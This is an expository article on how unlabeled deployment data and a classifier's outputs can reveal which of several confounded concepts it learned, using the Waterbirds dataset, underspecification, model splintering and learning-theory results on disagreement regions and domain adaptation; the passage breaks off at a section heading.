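# When unlabeled deployment data can reveal which concept a classifier learned

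## Background: one training set, several concepts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from examples that people have labeled, but more than one rule can fit the same examples. For example, in a set of bird photographs, every waterbird might have water behind it and every landbird might have land behind it. A neural network that responds only to the bird can label all of these pictures correctly, and so can one that responds only to the background. Both will also score perfectly on new pictures from the same source. But given a picture of a duck in a forest, the first network will label it a waterbird and the second will label it a landbird.

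After training, the classifier runs on new, unlabeled pictures. Whether those pictures can reveal which rule it learned depends on what they contain and on whether anyone may look at its outputs.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which also uses landbirds and waterbirds as its running example, lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans behaviour" as names for the general problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. In medicine, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs. It then does worse on patients who have no drain yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

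### The waterbird pictures

The bird example is a real dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set of 4,795 pictures, 95% of each bird type appears on its usual background and 5% on the other. The rarest combination, a waterbird on land, has 56 pictures.

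Those few exceptions matter because a rule based on background gets them wrong. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed the exceptions from the training set and named the result Waterbirds-CC, for complete correlation. They used the original validation pictures as unlabeled data. Sagawa and colleagues had split each bird type in those pictures evenly between the two backgrounds. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report that the two unusual combinations make up 40% and 10% of the unlabeled data, so the even split means the other two also make up 40% and 10%.

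| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | Training: covered, label "waterbird". In use: 10% of pictures | Training: empty. In use: 10% of pictures |
| **Landbird** | Training: empty. In use: 40% of pictures | Training: covered, label "landbird". In use: 40% of pictures |

Networks rely on the background even when the training set includes the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on the 95% version until it labeled every training picture correctly. On test pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each cell of the table weighted by its share of the training data. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where it did worst, was 60.0%. That figure would be 100% for a network that followed the bird perfectly and 0% for one that followed the background perfectly, since the second would get every picture in the two unusual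 cells wrong, so this network did neither. When they stopped training early, before the network had fitted the exceptions, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%, close to what a pure background rule would score.

The weakness also appears in models that nobody trained on these pictures. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which take both text and images, on whether a picture contained a waterbird. Every model showed a significant gap between pictures with the misleading cue and pictures without it, though the paper cautions that pasted-together pictures look unnatural and may cause errors of their own.

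### Concepts, distributions and the mix rate

A *concept* is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. Two concepts differ if they label some possible input differently, even if that input never occurs in practice. The *training distribution* is the source of the labeled examples, and the *deployment distribution* is the source of the unlabeled inputs the classifier receives in use. Many papers call these the source and target distributions.

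A *candidate concept* is a concept under consideration that fits the labeled training data. If only bird type and background count, a concept assigns a label to each of the four combinations, or cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible concepts. Training fixes the label in two cells and leaves the other two free, so 2² = 4 candidates remain.

| Candidate | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Share of deployment pictures labeled "waterbird" |
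|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | landbird | waterbird | 20% |
| Background | waterbird | landbird | 50% |
| Both (needs a waterbird and water) | landbird | landbird | 10% |
| Either (a waterbird or water is enough) | waterbird | waterbird | 60% |

Real images have far more than two features. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people want), illustrated this to Daniel Filan in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* with pictures of one handwritten digit above another. In each picture, both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a single zero would sort the pictures just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong suggests using the unlabeled data to decide which features deserve attention. If it contains many zeros above ones, the top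 and bottom digits are the useful features, but if it contains digits stitched together from mismatched halves, other features are more useful. The list of candidate features is therefore partly a human choice, and new inputs can show that it was too short.

Two concepts are *perfectly confounded* under a distribution if they give the same label to every input from that distribution. Bird and background are perfectly confounded in the Waterbirds-CC training data, but their labels sometimes differ in deployment. Confounding depends on the distribution as well as the concepts, which remain different rules even when their labels always agree. Daniels and colleagues state the condition as a correlation of 1 between the concepts' labels, which is equivalent when the labels are two-valued.

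A *diverging input* is one on which at least two candidates give different labels. The *mix rate*, written *r*, is the share of deployment inputs that are diverging inputs:

*r* = P( *Cᵢ*(*x*) ≠ *Cⱼ*(*x*) for at least one pair *i*, *j* ), with *x* from the deployment distribution.

For bird and background, *r* = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Adding "both" and "either" leaves *r* at 0.5, since all four candidates agree in the two cells that training covered. Some pairs of candidates disagree much less often. "Bird" and "both" differ only on waterbirds on land, which are a tenth of the pictures, so someone who saw every other kind of picture could not tell them apart.

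Two quantities in the literature are easy to mistake for *r*. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which a misleading concept agrees with the true one. With two concepts it equals 1 − *r*, so a ratio of 1 means perfect confounding and a ratio of 0 means that the two always disagree. Lee and colleagues use a "mix ratio", also written *r*, to describe the labeled training data. It is 0 when the training examples are perfectly confounded and 1 when they have the same mixture as the unlabeled set.

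The *learned concept* is the rule the trained classifier follows. It may not match any single candidate, as the network with 60.0% accuracy in its worst cell illustrates. The *intended concept* is the rule the people who built or use the classifier wanted.

### Three questions

Checking whether the candidate concepts diverge on the deployment inputs requires only the inputs and the candidates, so it can be done before the classifier exists. A person who can recognize ducks and lakes can look through the pictures for one in which the bird and the background suggest different labels. This means describing each picture by its bird and by its background, but neither description determines which label the picture should have.

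**(b) Which candidate does this classifier compute?** To answer this, an observer also needs the classifier's outputs on the inputs. If the classifier labels a landbird on a lake "waterbird", that rules out "bird" and "both". A waterbird in a forest then separates the remaining two, because "background" gives "landbird" and "either" gives "waterbird". If every picture kept the usual pairing, all four candidates would predict the same outputs, so the outputs couldn't distinguish them. A real network may follow the bird in some pictures with a given bird-background combination and the background in others, so the answer tends to be a rate.

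**(c) Which candidate did people intend?** An ornithologist may want the bird, while a surveyor mapping wetlands from wildlife photographs may want the background. Both could start with the same training pictures, obtain the same network and watch it label the same stream. The inputs and outputs would be identical, so answering this question requires a label on a picture where the two concepts give different answers, or some other evidence of what people wanted. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), whose experiments still include Waterbirds, notes a related limit on labeled training data. Two causal models can produce the same training distribution and disagree about which feature will remain reliable, so no method can identify the shortcut in general without side information.

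The phrase "inputs alone" can blur (a) and (b). It may mean only the pictures, or the pictures together with the classifier's outputs. Both count as unlabeled data in the ordinary sense, because no person has to supply a correct answer. But if the network has no influence on which pictures arrive, the same pictures arrive whichever rule it computes, so the pictures alone carry no information about (b). Once the outputs are available, one picture of a landbird on water eliminates two of the four candidates. Even a count of each output can help someone who knows the mix of pictures, since the four candidates would label 20%, 50%, 10% and 60% of them "waterbird".

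Another network's outputs cannot substitute for those of the classifier being studied. Lee and colleagues train a new network with several output heads, each of which fits the training labels, and push the heads to disagree on unlabeled inputs. Disagreement between the heads can reveal candidate concepts, but it does not show which one an existing classifier, trained in the ordinary way, has learned.

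### Underspecification and model splintering

Two research traditions have studied this problem. In machine learning, the central term is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could produce many different classifiers that do about equally well on held-out examples, which come from the training distribution but are set aside for testing. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and no basis for preferring one.

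D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, in which the wrong rule scores better on the training data. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so using the ink improves accuracy on the training distribution, and any classifier optimized for that accuracy would have to use it. In the fully confounded bird pictures, however, a network that follows the bird already scores perfectly and gains nothing from the background. The data lack the cases that would separate the rules. D'Amour and colleagues call this a lack of positivity. In causal inference, positivity is the requirement that every relevant combination of circumstances has some chance of occurring, and the two empty cells in the bird data violate it.

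The two kinds of failure should also look different across identically trained classifiers. If the data reward the wrong rule, the classifiers should all share the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues trained classifiers that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, the classifiers were about equally accurate on the training distribution but behaved differently on specially designed test inputs. So (b) has to be about one particular classifier, because knowing the training set and the training method may not be enough to answer it.

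In AI alignment, the problem was first called *model splintering*, a term Armstrong was using by 2020. In a later post, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman apply the term to features and concepts that are "valid in one world-model" but break down in the move to another. They call carrying a feature or concept across that move *concept extrapolation*. When the concept is a value, a goal or a reward function, they use the terms value splintering and value extrapolation.

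Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate the idea with death. Doctors could once define death as when the heart stopped, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always came with it. Heart surgery broke that correlation, and an AI police officer using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. In their view, nearly all human concepts outside mathematics are labels for bundles of correlated features, and a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. Armstrong uses the term broadly. In the interview with Filan, his examples range from a car in a new color, where the right extension is obvious, to a change in basic physics, where it may not be.

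A reader of the post with Gorman asked how splintering differs from underspecification. In the bird pictures, the two differ mainly in timing. The training set underspecifies the concept from the start, even if no landbird ever appears on a lake. Splintering requires a change in the world, or in the model of it, after which bird type and background no longer match.

Daniels and colleagues, including Armstrong and Gorman, later turned concept extrapolation into a machine-learning task. The task is to use labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs to produce a classifier that reproduces the intended concept in deployment. They accept that perfect confounding leaves the intended concept underspecified. Their method therefore aims first to produce a set of classifiers, one for each candidate concept, from which people can later select the one they wanted using a few labels.

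## Why concepts must come apart on observed inputs

Suppose an observer knows that a classifier follows either the bird or the background and wants to find out which. Call the two candidate concepts *C*₁ and *C*₂. The observer records the label the classifier gives to each of *n* independent deployment pictures but has no correct labels. How well the observer can identify the concept depends on *n* and the mix rate *r*.

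### Two named candidates

If a record contains no diverging input, *C*₁ and *C*₂ give the same label to every picture in it, so the classifier gives that label whichever of them it computes. The pictures themselves are also equally probable in both cases, since the classifier has no influence on what people photograph. The whole record is therefore equally probable under *C*₁ and *C*₂, and by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many pictures it contains.

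A single input that *C*₁ and *C*₂ label differently rules one of them out, because the classifier's output can match only one. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a test on this principle in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, modeled on a psychological test in which people must switch between rules for sorting cards. In their illustration, color, shape and size predict the label equally well in every training image. The test image is a small blue triangle. In training, small objects had label 1, triangles had label 2 and blue objects had label 3, so the classifier's output on this one image distinguishes the three candidates.

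The observer can therefore go wrong only if no diverging input turns up. Each picture fails to diverge with probability 1 − *r*, and because the pictures are independent, all *n* fail to diverge with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The observer then has to guess. If the two candidates were equally likely at the start, the guess is wrong half the time:

probability of error = (1 − *r*)ⁿ / 2.

No procedure can improve on this. Suppose a procedure outputs "*C*₁" with probability *g* when given a particular record without a diverging input. The record is the same whichever candidate is true, so *g* is also the same. The procedure is therefore wrong with probability 1 − *g* if *C*₁ is true and *g* if *C*₂ is true, which averages to one half for any *g*.

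This result is a case of Le Cam's bound. As *Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (2020) restates it, any test between two distributions has an error of at least (1 − *d*)/2, where *d* is their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. In the bird case, the event with the largest gap is that some diverging picture received the label *C*₁ gives it. This has probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ if the classifier computes *C*₁ and zero if it computes *C*₂, so *d* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which gives the formula above. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) adds that a test can avoid error altogether only if the two distributions have essentially disjoint supports, meaning that almost no data could have come from both. Here that requires *r* = 1, because at any lower mix rate all *n* pictures could be ordinary.

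In the waterbird data, a mallard on a lake and a sparrow among bamboo would leave the odds between "bird" and "background" even, but an albatross in a forest would show which concept the classifier learned. If the two concepts disagree on half of the pictures (*r* = 0.5), the error is 50% before any picture arrives, 25% after one, about 6% after three and 0.05% after ten. For "bird" against "both" (the rule that requires a waterbird and water), *r* is only 0.1, and ten pictures still leave an error of 17%. If every deployment picture kept the usual pairing of bird and background, the error would stay at 50% no matter how many pictures arrived.

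With all four candidates in play, 0.5 is the wrong number to put into the formula, even though half of the pictures still diverge. The observer now needs to see both unusual combinations. After *n* pictures, the chance of having missed landbirds on water is 0.6ⁿ and the chance of having missed waterbirds on land is 0.9ⁿ. Each missing combination forces a coin flip, so with four equally likely candidates the error is

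0.6ⁿ/2 + 0.9ⁿ/2 − 0.5ⁿ/4,

where the last term corrects for counting twice the cases in which both are missing. After ten pictures this is about 18%, nearly all of it from the rare waterbirds on land. So it isn't enough for some candidates to diverge somewhere. Every pair that the observer wants to tell apart has to diverge on an input that the observer sees.

The observer need not start from even odds. If the likelier candidate starts with probability *p*, the error becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ, and there can be good grounds for a high *p*. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, ten times each, on images in which several cues were perfectly confounded. On images of simple shapes, all three kinds preferred color by a wide margin. Someone who knew that result could guess that a new network of the same sort had learned color, and would probably be right, without seeing a single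 diverging input. But the guess relies on experiments with other networks that did include diverging inputs. If *r* = 0, the new network's own record can't confirm or correct it.

### What the proof takes for granted

The observer must be able to work out which label each candidate would give to each picture, which in practice means annotating pictures by cue. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends taking test images in which the cues are no longer aligned, labeling them once according to each cue, and computing the classifier's accuracy under each set of labels. Accuracy should be high for the cue the classifier learned and close to chance for the others. This answers question (b) but not question (c), what people intended.

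Whether a classifier that follows one cue scores close to chance on the others depends on the mix of test images. Scimeca and colleagues prove that if all combinations of cues are equally common, a classifier that follows one cue perfectly scores exactly 1/*L* on each of the others, where *L* is the number of labels. On a test set of only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, a network that followed the bird would score 0% under the background labels. Because there are only two labels, any prediction on these images that doesn't match the background must match the bird.

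The error at even odds is half the probability that the record contains no diverging input, however the inputs depend on each other. If the inputs are independent, that probability is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Without independence, it can lie anywhere from 1 − *nr* (or zero, if that is negative) up to 1 − *r*. For example, suppose a camera beside a lake takes a hundred pictures of the same duck within a minute. If one of them is not a diverging input, probably none of them is, so the hundred pictures give about as much evidence as one, and the probability is close to 1 − *r*. When *r* = 0, the probability is 1 in every case, so diverging inputs are needed whether or not the inputs are independent.

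The proof also covers only labels. Two networks that give the same labels could still differ in their confidence scores or internal computations, so examining those would provide further evidence.

### Classifiers that match neither candidate

The strongest assumption is that the classifier matches one of the candidates exactly. Let *s* be the share of diverging inputs on which its label agrees with *C*₁. If the match is exact, *s* is 1 or 0, and one diverging input is enough to identify the candidate. If *s* lies in between, one diverging input gives little information about *s*, so the observer has to estimate it from many. With *m* independent diverging inputs, the standard error of the estimate is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*), which is about five percentage points when *s* = 0.6 and *m* = 100. Inputs on which the candidates agree still contribute nothing to the estimate.

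The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on the 95% version of the dataset is an example of this, with 60% accuracy in the worst cell. An observer who trusted the two-candidate proof and stopped at the first picture from that cell would have a 60% chance of concluding that the network learned "bird" and a 40% chance of concluding that it learned "background", and would be certain in either case.

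A rate can also hide a definite rule. Suppose the network computes "both". It labels a landbird on water "landbird", as "bird" does, and a waterbird on land "landbird", as "background" does. Landbirds on water make up four fifths of the diverging pictures in deployment, so the observer would find that the network follows the bird 80% of the time. From that rate alone, the observer might conclude that the network mostly looks at the bird and sometimes slips. Splitting the rate by cell gives 100% for landbirds on water and 0% for waterbirds on land, which lets the observer predict what would happen if waterbirds on land became more common.

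Scimeca and colleagues encountered both complications. On the simple shapes, two of their three network types followed color almost perfectly and scored about a third on every other cue, which is chance with three labels. The other type, a 20-layer residual network, also followed size, shape and orientation to some degree. When age, gender and ethnicity were confounded in photographs of faces, the networks labeled these pictures perfectly, but none of the three cues dominated or accounted for that success on its own. The researchers suspected that the networks also used a cue nobody had annotated.

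That explanation may be right, but the accuracies do not establish it. With two labels and three cues, a network that took a majority vote among the cues would also label every confounded picture correctly. Over all combinations of cues, it would agree with each cue 75% of the time, so no single cue would explain its success even though it used only the three listed cues. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the network's outputs for each combination. A majority vote would give the same label to all faces of the same age group, gender and ethnicity, whereas a network that relied on an unlisted cue would give some of them different labels.

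With only two labels, a classifier that follows some unlisted concept is easy to miss, because its output on any input where *C*₁ and *C*₂ disagree will match one of them. It becomes detectable when it matches *C*₁ on some of these inputs and *C*₂ on others, or when it mislabels an ordinary picture on which both concepts agree, such as a landbird on land. The data can therefore refute the assumption that the classifier exactly matches *C*₁ or *C*₂, but finding no exceptions so far does not prove it.

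### When every labeling is a candidate

One way to avoid leaving a concept off the list is to include every rule that fits the labeled training pictures, however strange. Every picture outside the training set is then a diverging input, because for any candidate that labels it "waterbird", another labels it "landbird" and agrees with the first everywhere else. The mix rate on new pictures is therefore 1, the maximum.

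If every labeling that fits the training data counts as a candidate, seeing some of the classifier's outputs doesn't help an observer predict the next one. Ten new pictures can be labeled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all compatible with the training data. Each output the observer sees rules out half of the remaining labelings, but those left are always split evenly between the two possible labels for the next picture. After nine outputs, two labelings remain, and they disagree about the tenth picture. The observer knows what the classifier has done but has no basis for predicting what it will do next. Knowing that the candidates disagree on a picture doesn't help either, since they disagree on every new picture.

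With *q* labels and a set *D* of new inputs, Benoit and colleagues count *q*^|*D*| possible labelings, where |*D*| is the number of inputs in the set. They note that neural networks are flexible enough to produce practically any of these labelings while still fitting the training data. Covering the possibilities evenly could therefore take exponentially many candidates.

### A diverse set in which every member is wrong

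Benoit and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that keeping only a few candidates, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, does not guarantee that any of them is close to the intended concept. Lee and colleagues' method of training heads to disagree relies on something like this strategy. Benoit and colleagues consider two labels and call a set of labelings diverse if any two of them agree on at most half of the inputs in *D*. Whatever the intended labeling of *D* is, there is a diverse set of 2|*D*| − 1 labelings, none of which is right on more than half of the inputs.

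The proof in Benoit and colleagues uses a construction from coding theory called a Hadamard matrix. This is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Each row serves as a labeling of the inputs, with plus for one label and minus for the other. Adding the opposite of each row gives 2|*D*| labelings. Any two of these agree on half of the inputs, except that a row and its opposite agree on none.

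These labelings may not include the intended one. To include it, we pick any row, find the inputs on which it differs from the intended labeling, and flip the labels of those inputs in every labeling. The chosen row now matches the intended labeling. Flipping the same inputs in two labelings does not change where they agree, so the set is as diverse as before, and every other labeling agrees with the intended one on half of the inputs or on none. Excluding the intended labeling leaves 2|*D*| − 1 labelings.

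For four new pictures whose intended labels are waterbird, landbird, landbird, waterbird (W and L for short), the construction gives seven labelings:

| Labeling | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | W | L | L | W | 4 of 4 |
| A | W | W | L | L | 2 of 4 |
| B | W | L | W | L | 2 of 4 |
| C | W | W | W | W | 2 of 4 |
| D | L | L | W | W | 2 of 4 |
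| E | L | W | L | W | 2 of 4 |
| F | L | L | L | L | 2 of 4 |
| G | L | W | W | L | 0 of 4 |

Labeling G is the exact opposite of the intended one, so anyone who noticed this could reverse its labels and be right every time. Dropping G leaves six labelings that are each right exactly half the time.

The proposition needs a condition that its proof doesn't state, because Hadamard matrices do not exist in every size. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, explain that the only possible sizes are 1, 2 and multiples of 4. Hadamard matrices exist for every power of two, and since August 2026 mathematicians have had one for every multiple of 4 below 2,000. At other sizes the proposition can fail. For three pictures, it implies that there are five labelings, any two of which agree on at most one picture, but at most four such labelings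 exist. The gap is easy to fix, because removing at most three inputs brings any larger set to a multiple of 4. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for more than two labels. If the number of labels *q* is prime and |*D*| is a power of *q*, there are *q*|*D*| − 1 labelings that agree pairwise on at most 1/*q* of the inputs and are each right on at most 1/*q* of them.

### Where the restriction can come from

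Proposition 2 shows that useless diverse sets exist, but not that training will find one. A neural network has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit its data equally well. Benoit and colleagues measured how much of this bias remains when a method forces the learned labelings to disagree. They sorted the ten classes of a standard set of small photographs into two groups of five. In the labeled pictures, they made this intended labeling perfectly confounded with another that networks learn easily. In the unlabeled pictures, the two labelings were uncorrelated. They then collected the labelings produced by Lee and colleagues' method and a related one called D-BAT.

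To test whether a labeling was arbitrary, the researchers trained two new networks on it from different random starting points and measured how often the two agreed on further pictures. They agreed on 83% of pictures for the intended labeling, and on 63% for a labeling that was correct on the training pictures and random on the new ones. The labelings from the two methods reached 81% and 82%, so they were far from random. However, D-BAT's test accuracy against the intended labels was only 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The learning algorithm had restricted the candidates to rules that networks learn easily, and the intended concept was only one such rule. The experiment builds on earlier work by Atanov and colleagues, who found many labelings that networks learn easily and that differ from the human categories.

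Inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree are therefore necessary for answering (b), but not sufficient. The list of candidates must also be short enough that the output on one picture is evidence about the output on the next. The unlabeled record can't shorten the list that far, because every output in it is compatible with either label on any future input. In the waterbird example, people shortened the list by deciding that only bird type and background counted, and the face photographs suggest that the answer can be trusted only as far as that decision can.

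Daniels and colleagues build their restrictions into the method. In their problem statement, they assume that the concepts disagree on some deployment inputs, and their algorithm takes a lower bound on the mix rate as a setting. They also assume that the boundaries of human concepts run through sparse regions, where few inputs fall, so a rule that cuts through a dense cluster of similar pictures is a poor candidate. This assumption could plausibly exclude most of the 1,024 labelings of ten pictures. The observer can use the unlabeled inputs to find the sparse regions, but has to assume that a concept's boundary lies there.

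## What learning theory says about regions of disagreement

Learning theory shortens the list of candidates before any data arrive, by fixing a class *H* of allowed rules. The *version space* *V* is the set of rules in *H* that fit every labeled training example. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two rules in the version space give different labels. In the notation of Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, it is

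DIS(*V*) = { *x* : *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*) for some *h*₁, *h*₂ in *V* }.

If the version space is the list of candidates, the diverging inputs are the inputs in the region of disagreement, and the mix rate is the probability that a deployment input falls in that region. A hypothesis class smaller than the set of all labelings can shrink the region and can also make a classifier's output on one input evidence about its output on another.

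### Two small examples

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule in *H* labels an input positive if it is at least some threshold *z* and negative otherwise. The training data contain a negative example at 0.3 and a positive one at 0.7. The version space then consists of the rules with thresholds above 0.3 and at most 0.7, and the disagreement region is the interval between the two points. At 0.2 or 0.9, every remaining rule gives the same label, so the classifier's output doesn't help an observer tell which rule it learned. But if the classifier labels 0.5 positive, its threshold is at most 0.5, and the observer can predict that it will also label 0.6 positive.

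The four cells of the bird data allow a similar calculation. Let *b* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *g* be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. A linear rule gives the label "waterbird" when *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*g* > *t*, for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and some cutoff *t*. All four candidates have this form:

| Candidate | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0 | 0 |
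| Background | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Restricting the class to linear rules therefore removes none of the candidate rules. The disagreement region consists of the two cells with no training examples, and the observer still needs to see an output from each.

If *t* is fixed at 0 and ties are excluded, reversing both features reverses the sign of the sum, so opposite corners of the square must get opposite labels. This rules out "both" and "either", which give the two empty corners the same label, and leaves only "bird" and "background". The disagreement region is unchanged, but the output for a single landbird on water is now enough to identify the concept, because it determines the output for waterbirds on land. The size of the region alone therefore does not determine how many outputs an observer needs.

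### Asking for labels only inside the region

In 1994, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner based a learning algorithm on the disagreement region. Hanneke (2011) calls this algorithm the first general-purpose strategy of its kind in *Activized Learning*. The algorithm goes through a pool of unlabeled inputs one at a time. If two rules in the version space disagree on an input, it requests the label and discards the rules that got it wrong. If all the rules agree, it infers the label.

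With the threshold data above, the algorithm would not request a label at 0.9. It would request one at 0.5, and a positive answer would shrink the region to the interval from 0.3 to 0.5. It would then skip 0.6 and request a label at 0.4. The algorithm takes inputs in the order they come and does not look for the most informative one. A method that could pick the midpoint of the region each time would do better still, since ten requests would cut the region's width from 0.4 to less than 0.0004.

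Hanneke lists human experts, scientific experiments and computer simulations as possible sources of labels, and a trained classifier could supply them just as well. The algorithm converges on the concept people intended if they supply the labels, or on the concept a classifier learned if the labels are its outputs and that concept belongs to *H*. The same mathematics therefore applies to questions (b) and (c), with a different source of labels for each.

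How fast the algorithm works depends on how quickly the region shrinks as the surviving rules improve. Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* measures this. Let *B*(*h*, *ε*) be the set of rules in *H* that disagree with a rule *h* on at most a share *ε* of inputs. The coefficient of *h* is

*θ* = the largest value, over all *ε* > 0, of P( DIS(*B*(*h*, *ε*)) ) / *ε*

The disagreement coefficient of a rule *h* is the supremum, over *ε* > 0, of the probability that an input falls where rules within *ε* of *h* disagree, divided by *ε*. For thresholds under a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, the rules within *ε* of *h* are those whose thresholds lie within *ε* of its own, on either side. They disagree on an interval of length 2*ε*, so the coefficient is 2.

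The coefficient is larger for other classes. If the rules are intervals, with positive labels inside and negative labels outside, the coefficient of a rule *h* whose interval has length *L* is 1/*L* or 4, whichever is larger. For an interval of length 0.01 it is 100, because a rule with a tiny interval anywhere else still agrees with *h* on almost all inputs, and on every input at least one such rule disagrees with *h*.

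Hanneke uses the coefficient to show that the region keeps halving. Suppose the region has probability *p*. After enough labels from inside it, every surviving rule is wrong on at most 1/(2*θ*) of the region, which is at most *p*/(2*θ*) of all inputs. By the definition of *θ*, the region where rules this accurate disagree has probability at most *θ* × *p*/(2*θ*) = *p*/2. Each halving takes a number of labels roughly proportional to *θ* and to the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels requested.

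### Why the coefficient does not carry over to deployment

The definition uses the same distribution for both the distances and the probabilities. Hanneke shows that if two distributions' probabilities for any set of inputs differ by at most a factor of *K*, their coefficients differ by at most a factor of *K*². But if deployment contains inputs that training never produced, no finite *K* exists, so the result does not apply.

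The threshold example shows that a coefficient computed on the training distribution may not reflect disagreement in deployment. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on 0 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 1, with none in the gap between. A rule with its threshold at 0.5 still has a coefficient of 2. Rules within *ε* of it can have thresholds anywhere in the gap, but the gap has no training probability, so only the two slivers just outside it contribute to the coefficient. If deployment inputs are uniform from 0 to 1, however, 40% fall in the gap, where rules that are perfect on the training distribution disagree. Similarly, "bird" and "background" are at distance 0 in the fully confounded training data and 0.5 in deployment.

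How the inputs are arranged can matter as much. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, studied decision trees, which label an input by a sequence of tests on single features. When the *n* data points fill a regular grid and no path through the tree tests a feature twice, the coefficient grows only as a power of the logarithm of *n*. When the points all lie on a diagonal line, a tree can differ from a constant rule on any single point. Every point is therefore in the disagreement region of the trees that differ from that rule on just one point, and the coefficient is at least *n*.

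Hanneke and Kpotufe's *transfer exponent*, from *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), relates the two distributions directly. If some rule in the class is correct on both, the exponent is a number *ρ* for which every rule *h* in the class satisfies

deployment error of *h* ≤ *C* × (training error of *h*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *C* is a constant. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), *n* training examples are then worth about *n*^(1/*ρ*) examples from deployment. If no set of inputs is more than *C* times as likely in deployment as in training, *ρ* = 1 works with that same *C*, as *Help Me Help You* (2024) notes.

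The exponent *ρ* depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.5, and a training input falls within distance *t* of it with probability 2*t*² on each side, so few training inputs lie near the boundary. If deployment inputs are uniform, a misplaced threshold with deployment error *t* has training error 2*t*². This gives *ρ* = 2, and 10,000 training examples are about as useful as 100 deployment examples. If the two distributions are swapped, *ρ* is 1/2, and training examples are more useful than deployment examples because more of them fall near the boundary.

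Under perfect confounding, no finite exponent exists. If "bird" is correct, "background" has a training error of zero and a deployment error of 0.5. Any positive power of zero, times any constant, is still zero, so it cannot reach 0.5. More labeled pictures from the training distribution therefore do not help distinguish the two concepts.

### When a learner has to label everything

In *domain adaptation*, a learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs, and must label the deployment inputs correctly. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make this possible: the training and deployment inputs have similar distributions, some rule in the class has low error on both, and the correct label for a given input does not change. They proved that if either of the first two fails, the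 remaining assumptions do not guarantee success.

In the bird data, whether people intended the labels to describe the bird or the background, some rule labels every picture correctly, and no picture's correct label changes between training and deployment. The only assumption that fails is that the two distributions are similar. Either label for a landbird on water is wrong under one of the two intentions. If the intentions are equally likely, every algorithm has an average error of at least *r*/2 = 25%, however many unlabeled pictures it sees.

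Unlabeled inputs can still reduce the need for labels when stronger assumptions hold. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) describes settings in which the total number of examples must grow with the number of possible inputs. However, most of those examples can be unlabeled deployment data, and the labeled sample can be about as small as in ordinary learning.

Two newer frameworks avoid the impossibility by letting the learner decline to answer, one on individual inputs and the other on the whole deployment set.

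### PQ learning: declining on individual inputs

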